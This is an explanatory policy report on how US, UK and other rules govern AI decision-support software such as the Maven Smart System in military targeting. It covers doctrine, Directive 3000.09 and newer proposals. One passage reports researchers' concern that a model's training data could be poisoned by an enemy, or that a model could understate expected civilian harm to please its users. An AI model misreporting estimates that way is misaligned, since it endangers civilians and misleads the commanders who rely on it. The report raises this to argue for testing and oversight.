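# Written rules for AI decision support in military targeting: authorisation, logging and review

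## What does AI decision support do in targeting, and who decides to strike?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend military decisions but does not itself release a weapon. Armed forces use such systems for many jobs, from ammunition supply to translation, but their use in targeting, which means choosing what to attack and how, has drawn the most attention. In targeting, the software merges intelligence from many sources, identifies possible targets, ranks them, matches them with weapons and estimates the damage a strike would do. Anything it produces for a human to consider is an advisory output. Authorisation is a separate act, in which a person with delegated authority decides that forces may attack a particular target. Engagement authority means both that delegated power and the person who holds it.

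Militaries used computers to support targeting decisions long before the current wave of AI. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) distinguish older tools, which follow fixed rules and always return the same answer for the same inputs (such as an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed), from newer ones, which find statistical patterns in large datasets. People often struggle to trace how the newer tools get from an input to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are also wary of the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the human's role, when it sometimes weakens that role.

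The term AI-DSS has no settled definition, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) offers a usable one based on six functions. The system takes in data of all kinds, generates insights suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares one picture of the situation among many people, and connects to existing military systems. The automation function does not fit well with the word "advisory", because it includes formatting target assignments and execution orders and sending them to units after a human has decided.

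### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which grew out of the Department of Defense's Project Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Maven as a platform that brings many data sources onto one screen and hosts separate tools for different tasks. These include fusing intelligence, identifying and tracking objects and people, drafting and comparing courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. The degree of automation varies by task, so there is no single answer to whether Maven picks the targets.

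Militaries want AI decision support partly because it could ease the load on their analysts. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose (*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*) that his command collected far more information than its analysts could process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success, but that by 2022 a team of 20 there was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. That comparison covers staffing and doesn't show how often either team was right.

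Use of Maven has since spread quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as space. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a senior official told a conference the system had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps widened its own licensing on 1 October. Not all of these users work on targets. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis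 systems, the department's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, as Harper reported. That averages about 340 targets a day, or one about every four minutes. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley also described the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. An opinion piece, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 strikes. But "supported by Maven" could mean that the software first proposed the target or only that staff kept the target's file there, and the public figures do not separate the two.

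Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Following one target through the process helps show what such a decision consists of.

### A hypothetical warehouse, and the law that applies to it

In an invented example, an AI-DSS nominates a warehouse on the edge of a town as an enemy ammunition store. It has combined three sources: last week's satellite images, which show military-style trucks at the loading bay; intercepted phone traffic that places an enemy supply officer nearby; and a four-year-old database entry that lists the site as an army depot. The software ranks the warehouse ninth among sixty candidates that morning. About twenty civilians work in the building next door during the day, and a clinic stands 150 metres away.

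International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on anyone who would attack it.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.
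- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precaution** requires those who plan and decide to do everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one.

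So the warehouse is a lawful target if it holds ammunition, and the clinic and the neighbours then affect whether, when and with what weapon anyone may strike it. These duties apply to people and states whether or not they used software. If the database entry is wrong, a high ranking does not make the building a military objective.

### The targeting cycle, step by step

The fullest public account of the American targeting process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon has since revised this doctrine, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it approved the new version in April 2026. The 2018 edition divides the targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment.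 Staff often work on several phases at once.

The targeting cycle starts before there is any target, with guidance from the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation. The guidance sets priorities, criteria for identifying targets and the actions allowed against them. It also names anyone to whom the commander delegates the power to validate targets or approve the target list. Staff then use software to search databases for objects that meet the criteria.

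In target development, analysts study how an enemy system such as ammunition supply works, decide which parts matter, and open an electronic folder on each candidate. An AI-DSS can recognise trucks in imagery, connect them with intercepted calls, and sort the results by apparent importance. The warehouse's nomination and its ninth place are advisory outputs of this step. Under the 2018 doctrine, a nomination needs further development and must pass the command's quality checks before it joins the list of candidate targets.

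The commander may also ask the intelligence agencies to vet a candidate target. The Joint Chiefs made vetting optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. They meant it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses. The commander still has the authority to strike if the agencies express doubts. The warehouse, with its old database entry, looks like a good case for vetting, but someone has to notice the entry's age and request it.

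The next step is target validation, in which a board or similar body checks that the candidate serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. Software can lay out the evidence and show the date of each item, if someone recorded it. Old data is a real risk. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths. An initial US inquiry found US forces likely responsible. Hüsch and colleagues attribute the strike to faulty historical data, which they count as a human error. They think AI tools almost certainly played some part in handling the target, but the department has not disclosed what part.

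Staff also check the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Under US doctrine, a listed place is not a target, and a commander who wants to attack one must first have it removed from the list. Germany's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), makes clear that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so an attack on a listed place does not always break the law. A computer can easily compare coordinates with the list and warn staff about the clinic near the warehouse if it is listed, but it will miss a clinic that opened last month if nobody has entered it.

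The collateral damage estimate is a structured forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Trained and certified staff normally produce it using a standard method. Software already pairs weapons with targets and calculates likely effects, and it can rerun the estimate for a smaller bomb or for a night attack, when people near the warehouse have gone home. The Joint Chiefs cautioned that small changes in conditions can alter these estimates, and they ruled out deciding a strike by a numerical process alone. They warned, for example, that if a system imports weather data automatically, the user may not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster checked it. If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president.

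A military lawyer, called a staff judge advocate in the US, reviews the choice of target and the forces assigned to it, then advises the commander, who makes the decision. Hüsch and colleagues do not list legal review among the tasks of Maven's tools, though the lawyer may well be reading a folder that software helped to fill.

In the planned version of the cycle, commanders usually authorise a list of targets. Staff merge nominations into a draft list in order of priority, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves, rejects or changes it. Planners normally brief the commander on a summary of the plan. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, one day's strikes would cover more than 300 targets. A commander is unlikely to study that many folders personally, although staff may have prepared many of them months earlier. "A human decided" can therefore mean that an officer examined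 the warehouse closely, or only that an officer approved a list that included it.

After a target is approved, component headquarters, such as the air headquarters, issue tasking orders, units plan their missions, and crews must confirm that the target is at the planned location and still matches its description in the plan. An AI-DSS can track the site, suggest which aircraft to use and pass messages along. If the trucks leave and displaced families move into the warehouse, the people carrying out the strike have to stop it.

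In the assessment phase, analysts judge the damage, how well the weapon worked, any civilian harm and whether to strike again. Maven's tools also help with this. Under the 2018 doctrine, machine-readable reports would update databases automatically. This would save labour, but a mistaken report could then become evidence for the next target nomination.

In 2018, the Joint Chiefs classed automation as "decision support technology" and urged commanders to automate steps where possible. They also told staff not to let it replace their own targeting expertise.

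### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Most of the process above is deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to put the target into a plan. This is slow in the air component, where the standard lead time for planning a day's sorties is 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff identify too late for the plan, or did not choose for it, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. For example, the warehouse is fixed, but if a drone films crews loading missiles there at noon, a strike that afternoon would be dynamic.

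Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Validation, the check for restrictions, the damage estimate and the decision to attack all fall within the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs kept the same general standards of diligence for deliberate and dynamic targeting but accepted that a dynamic target may have less information on file. They also let commanders delegate authority to lower levels for urgent targets, and noted that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons might complete most of the steps itself, with much shorter coordination and approval.

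The speed of an AI-DSS is most useful to a commander in this situation, which is also when the person deciding has the least time to question the system's output.

### The kinds of written rule

Several kinds of document govern these steps. The table gives the US versions in rough order of legal force.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that joined it and, through them, their forces | The member states, by agreement; a state may also withdraw |
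| Statute | The department, its forces and anyone else the law covers | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
| Presidential order | Executive departments and agencies | The president in office |
| Directive or instruction | The parts of the department it names | The official who issued it, a successor or a superior |
| Doctrine | Joint forces, with room for a commander's judgement | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for joint doctrine |
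| Rules of engagement | Forces in the operation | The issuing authority or a superior |
| Unit procedure | Members of the unit | The unit's commander or a superior |
| Contract | The company and the government | The parties, under the contract's terms |

A lower rule can usually tighten a higher one but not loosen it. For example, a commander may forbid all strikes within 200 metres of a clinic but may not waive the duty of distinction. The main treaties here are the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as part of the law of war. Congress could write rules for AI-DSS into statute, and a House committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 proposed to extend the department's AI policy to software that supports target development. The best-known directive in this field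 is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Chairman's instructions set the detailed standards for target development, no-strike lists and damage estimates.

Doctrine has less force than law but more than advice. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff called their doctrine authoritative and told commanders to follow it unless they judged that exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise. NATO doctrine is less binding. In a reservation to a later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the United States kept the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting operations, because the country defines a target more narrowly than the alliance does. Doctrine also changes fairly often. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announced an update of the service's targeting publication with 50 revised definitions and added requirements on civilian harm.

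Rules of engagement appear below doctrine in the table, but in practice they bind a soldier more tightly because they are orders. They set out when and how forces may fight, and the president, the defence secretary and commanders use them to apply policy as well as law. For example, they could require a more senior officer to approve any strike near a clinic. Outsiders seldom see the current rules, and the instruction on referring sensitive targets up the chain of command is also classified. The public can therefore read much more about the general process than about the limits in force on a given day.

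A contract can require Palantir to deliver a feature, keep records or give the government access to them. But the contract is outside the chain of command, so it does not give the company authority over a strike or give an officer permission to attack the warehouse.

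## Do US rules on autonomous weapons cover systems that only advise?

US rules on autonomous weapons mostly do not cover systems that only advise. The main policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover an AI-DSS that nominates a target but cannot fire on it. Some broader rules on military AI do apply to such software, but they are much less specific, and President Trump revoked the most detailed of them in June 2026. He also ordered the department to update the directive, and analysts disagree about whether the new version should cover advice as well as weapons.

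### What the directive covers

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and was the first major update, as Scharre (2023) noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. (Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original.)

The directive binds every part of the department, including the services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, but nobody outside it. So it does not apply to the CIA, and it affects a company such as Palantir only through the company's contracts. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the United States still had no government-wide policy.

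The department classifies weapons by what they do once activated. An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which need no approval to begin an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of one model.

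A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time its shot and steer itself onto the target, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it attacks. Maven also performs several of these functions. But the department's rules exclude "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", along with mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and unguided munitions.

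The directive's requirements for covered weapons do not apply to an AI-DSS, however much a strike depends on its output. The department must test covered weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. It must use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, build controls that trained operators readily understand, and certify that operators have had the training. It must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

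### The warehouse under the definitions

The hypothetical warehouse shows where the boundary lies. The result depends on how forces go on to attack it.

| How forces attack the warehouse | What Directive 3000.09 covers |
|---|---|
| The AI-DSS ranks the warehouse, a commander approves it, and the crew of an aircraft drop an unguided bomb | Neither the software nor the bomb |
| The AI-DSS ranks it, a commander approves it, and a crew fire a missile that homes in on the building | The missile, as a semi-autonomous weapon, but not the software |
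| Software on an armed drone spots the trucks and marks the warehouse on a screen, and the drone's operator selects it | The drone and its software, as a semi-autonomous weapon |
| A commander sends an armed drone to look for ammunition stores, and it picks the warehouse and strikes | The drone, as an autonomous weapon |
| The AI-DSS sends the coordinates to an armed drone, which strikes without anyone's approval | Probably both, as an autonomous weapon, if they count as one weapon system |

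The directive therefore covers software that marks the warehouse on a screen if the software is part of an armed drone, but not if it runs at a headquarters. The person looking at the screen could have the same information and the same amount of time in both places.

The definitions also do not depend on why the operator chose a target. If a pilot attacks the warehouse because a commander approved it, and the commander approved it because the software ranked it highly, the missile is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The department designed its tests to stop weapons from hitting unintended targets, so a missile that accurately hits a wrongly nominated building can pass all of them. If faulty historical data caused the strike on the girls' school in Minab, as the RUSI commentary concluded, more testing of the munition would not have prevented it.

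The exclusion is less firm for software with a direct link to a weapon. The directive does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms. A lawyer could argue that an AI-DSS is part of the same weapon system as the drone that receives its coordinates, and the argument gets stronger as people do less between the recommendation and the launch. Some AI-DSS already format and send orders once a person has decided, so such an arrangement may be advisory only because of a single approval step.

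A weapon's category can also depend partly on procedure. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision to attack, so forces use it as a semi-autonomous weapon. Tan attributes this limit to both the system's design and standard operating procedure.

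### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known rule requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level varies with the setting. It can depend on what the weapon does, how much time there is, where forces use it and how it might fail.

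This is mainly a rule about design. A weapon can comply if it allows people to exercise judgement, even if they exercise little before a particular strike. The rule also does not require a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who approves each attack. A department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines weapons that need no further human input and explains how senior officials can approve them.

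The directive also requires individuals who authorise, direct or operate a covered weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. An officer who authorises a homing missile against the warehouse has this duty because the missile is a covered weapon. But the directive does not cover how the officer should treat the software's recommendation, such as whether to open the underlying sources or ask how old they are.

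Extending the phrase to AI-DSS would clarify little by itself. At the pace of the 2026 Iran campaign, a commander could call a brief look at each target folder "appropriate", and critics would have no agreed standard for disputing that. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would apply the same words to the planning of attacks, also without explaining them.

### The department's AI ethical principles

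The five AI principles that the defence secretary adopted in February 2020 apply to advisory software, because they cover the department's "AI capabilities" in general. The 2023 directive repeats them as conditions on AI in weapons.

The first principle, "responsible", means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" means that each system should have explicit, well-defined uses and that the department should test it for those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

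In the warehouse case, traceability would mean that staff using the system could find out that one of its three sources was four years old. Reliability would rule out counting civilians in the building next door with a tool that the department had tested only for recognising trucks. These standards are useful but very general. They don't specify an error rate, who must approve a system, or what a record of its use should contain, so two commands could both claim to follow them while checking targets very differently.

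These rules may also change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an early 2026 order implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints on AI.

### The 2024 framework

The Biden administration took a different approach in its October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework. The framework's rules depended on what an agency used AI for, not on whether the AI was part of a weapon. It prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

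One prohibition dealt directly with targeting. Agencies could not use AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested it for that purpose and the estimates were overseen by trained people who took responsibility for them. This was in effect a conditional permission, but it was much more specific than anything in Directive 3000.09 about advisory software. In the warehouse example, it would have covered the estimate of harm to the clinic and the twenty or so people working next door.

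A use of AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. The warehouse's ranking might have qualified, depending on how heavily the commander relied on it. For high-impact uses, the minimum practices included assessing the risks beforehand, testing under realistic conditions, training operators and monitoring the system in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice by explaining in writing why following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

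### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the phrase almost certainly includes it, since the framework was the main guidance that came with NSM-25. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration repealed NSM-25 because it thought the memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors.

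EPIC objected that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent framework to protect rights. But Trump ordered a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days. He wanted it to include reporting requirements and to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. He also ordered a classified annex by the same deadline, so some of the new rules may never become public.

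Accountability remains one of the new policy's four "pillars", and under it commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". The obligations listed in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and Americans' privacy. The paragraph therefore confirms that responsibility stays in the chain of command, but it adds no duty to check an AI-generated target. A commander's duty to verify a target, for example that a warehouse holds ammunition, comes from the law of war.

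NSPM-11's passage on "assurance" is more relevant to an AI-DSS, because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. The agencies must test these systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and can take corrective action. NSPM-11 leaves the test methods to later work.

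Michael Horowitz, who had the job of updating Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon in 2022, thinks NSPM-11 shows more continuity than change. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Nguyen give separate assessments, he calls the emphasis on a human chain of command consistent with NSM-25, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy responsibly. His point about continuity holds for the broad principle that humans answer for the use of AI. It is less convincing for damage estimates, because the framework had set specific conditions for them and NSPM-11 sets none.

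### Has the department updated the directive?

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's other title since September 2025) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year. According to Horowitz, an update was already expected before the order.

No new version appears to be public, so only the 2023 definitions are available to examine. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023 in a copy dated 13 August 2026, three weeks before the deadline. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found nothing newer. The department may have missed the deadline, or finished an update without releasing it, since it restricts access to some of its directives.

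### Three proposals for the new version

The most direct proposal is to bring AI-DSS into the directive. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that officials have neglected these systems because they wrongly assume that software preserves human judgement if it doesn't carry out the attack. In their view, the software structures the choice before a person sees it. For instance, a commander shown a ranked list of sixty possible targets may never consider one that was left out, or ask why a warehouse ranked ninth rather than fortieth.

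They want the department to add four requirements:

- A specific person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force.
- Human operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.
- The department keeps logs and readable traces of the AI's reasoning, so that people can explain and audit its outputs.
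- Lawyers review every AI-DSS as a "means or method of warfare".

Rosen and Anderson-Samways base their case partly on ways that advanced AI models could fail. For example, an enemy might corrupt a model's training data, or a model might understate expected civilian harm because its users want low estimates. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways say only that they could plausibly affect military systems. That seems a fair reason to require testing, but it is weaker evidence of how often fielded systems fail, and nobody has published that rate.

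Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would instead change the definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they argue that the "kill chain" itself, meaning the software that fuses sensor data, chooses targets and directs weapons, should count as a weapon system. They point out that the existing definition depends on what a system does, yet people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

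If an AI-DSS sent the warehouse's coordinates to a drone that attacks without approval, the new definition would clearly bring the software and drone under the directive together. It would still leave out the ordinary AI-DSS, because a commander has to intervene before anyone attacks. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then reach any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This test is much wider, and software that nominates a warehouse would probably meet it. The department would have to choose between the two tests, and its choice would decide whether the directive covers Maven's targeting tools.

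Their aims also differ from those of Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Bondar and Mande want the United States to adopt autonomy faster. They estimate that drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and they regard the software that coordinates the drones as the decisive capability. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from its autonomous weapons in combat. They argue that a wider definition would help the military build and govern such software properly.

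Tan's proposal is the most modest. He argued in Just Security in July 2026 that the directive needs clearer definitions but no overhaul. In his main example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted for the tanks one by one.

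Tan also asks the department to clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit into its categories, and he notes that AI already advises on parts of the kill chain in the war with Iran. He sees the same gap as the other authors but does not ask for particular duties to fill it. Clearer categories would help a commander know which rules apply. But if the department confirmed that advisory software is not a weapon, the directive would regulate the warehouse's nomination no more than it does now.

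### Would wider coverage slow useful tools?

The main objection to covering AI-DSS is that new rules would delay software that forces need. The White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption, and it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed that the 2012 version of the existing directive prohibited autonomous weapons. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive argued in War on the Rocks that such myths had created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to autonomy.

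These complaints concern military AI and autonomous weapons in general, but they apply fairly easily to AI-DSS. Maven's developers can update its software far more often than engineers redesign a missile. Under the current directive, a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms can require senior approval again. Applying the same rule to Maven could delay improvements for months, including ones that protect civilians, such as a better warning that a target is close to a clinic.

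The department could, however, extend the directive to AI-DSS without requiring senior approval. The directive already exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that approval while holding them to its standards on testing, training and design. The department could also limit the rules to tools that nominate or rank targets or estimate damage, which would spare the many Maven users who do other work. In a joint article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads NSPM-11 as treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Commanders can act faster on recommendations they have good reason to trust, so some testing may save time later.

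This reply works well for testing, training and record-keeping, where much of the work is done once per system or by the software. It works less well for Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal that people review each AI-generated target at every stage. If AI had generated all of the roughly 340 daily targets in the Iran campaign, reviewing each one in all six phases of the targeting cycle would have meant about 2,000 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, that is some 340 hours of work, or more than 40 people on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could probably find that many people, but the reviews would be harder to complete in dynamic targeting, where a target such as a truck may leave before a second reviewer has opened the file.

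Officers might still misread a new rule, as they did the old one, and avoid software that it allows. The department could reduce that risk by listing the exempt advisory tools in the directive, as it already does for weapons that do not need senior approval.

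## What do other militaries and international bodies ask for in writing?

Britain, Australia and NATO have all published texts on military AI that cover advisory software, which the American Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The British and Australian texts bind defence staff and require someone to be accountable for each system, but neither sets out what a commander must check before approving a target that software has nominated. The main international texts also cover decision support, usually as one kind of military AI among many, but none is binding on states.

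The most detailed of these texts is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) is newer and much shorter. NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021. Other international texts include the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023; the documents of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits; and two UN General Assembly resolutions.

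The table shows whether each text covers an AI-DSS, whether it binds anyone, whether it makes a particular person responsible, and whether anyone could check that people follow it.

| Text | Covers AI-DSS? | Binding? | Responsible person? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: JSP 936 | Yes, by name | On defence staff, with room for exceptions | A senior officer in each organisation, and people for each system | Partly, through yearly statements to the ministry |
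| Australia: 2026 policy | Yes, with all other AI | On defence staff | An Accountable Officer for each system | Partly, through documented handovers and outside oversight |
| NATO: six principles | Yes, with all other AI | A commitment by the allies | No | Not by the principles alone |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | No, but it asks for senior oversight | No |
| REAIM documents | Yes, with other military AI | No | No | No |
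| UN resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Yes, with other military AI | No | No | No |

### JSP 936 in Britain

The ministry addressed JSP 936 to all its staff, from researchers to the people who use a system in the field. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as they can. But a team that cannot meet a "must" can still act within the policy, at least for a while, if it understands the risk and plans how it will comply. In a cover note, the ministry called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

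The directive's scope is clearer. The ministry lists decision-support tools as covered, such as software that develops courses of action or divides tasks between crewed and uncrewed units. It also lists software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery. In the warehouse example, both the tool that spotted the trucks and the tool that ranked the building ninth would be covered. Common office software such as Microsoft's Copilot is exempt, but only where the material it produces carries little risk. An officer who asked an office assistant to summarise the warehouse's target folder could hardly rely on that exemption.

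Such rules would already be useful to the British military. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system that British forces tried out in Estonia during a NATO exercise in 2025. Officials presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

A few of the British rules deal specifically with advice. Staff must label AI-based digital systems as such, and must mark any document or image that AI helped to produce. Where a system gives an operator "advice", they should also identify other sources of information and their origins, to show how much the AI may be influencing the decision. If staff followed the compulsory "must" rules, a commander reading the warehouse's folder would see that AI had helped to compile it. Other sources could reveal that the database entry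 was four years out of date, but identifying them is a "should", which makes it only good practice.

The directive rests on five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Human-centricity requires teams to identify everyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, expressly including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess its possible effects on each group. Under the principle of understanding, the ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, so it relies on testing to show how well the system performs overall. Testing is a reasonable way to decide whether to field a system, but it helps much less with a single strike. A commander who knows that the software is right nine times in ten still doesn't know whether it is right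 about a particular warehouse.

The ministry's general standard is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". It declined to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does its job. For every agreed context of use, someone must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the context changes, the ministry expects staff to review both. An AI-DSS that forces had used to plan strikes days ahead would presumably need another review before they used it for targets that might move within the hour.

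Each large defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have done so, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The RAISO's job is to make sure the organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to pass problems up. The ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and RAISOs do not certify or deploy systems. If a British strike hit the clinic because of a bad recommendation, the commander would have to explain the strike, and the RAISO would have to explain the organisation's safeguards.

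Each year, the organisations must send the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, a statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. In its 2025 report, a public summary of these statements, the ministry concluded that the work was at a "formative stage", though the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI at all. These findings rest on the organisations' own accounts, which readers outside the ministry cannot check against the evidence. The ministry also has an advisory panel, including outside critics, that advises on principles and policy and reviews case studies. It had met ten times by the time of the report.

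Part 2 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not available to the general public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research tool made with the ministry's science laboratory. Suppliers can read more than the public can. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a guide that helps industry follow the ministry's approach, with "system cards" that document each system and its risks in one place.

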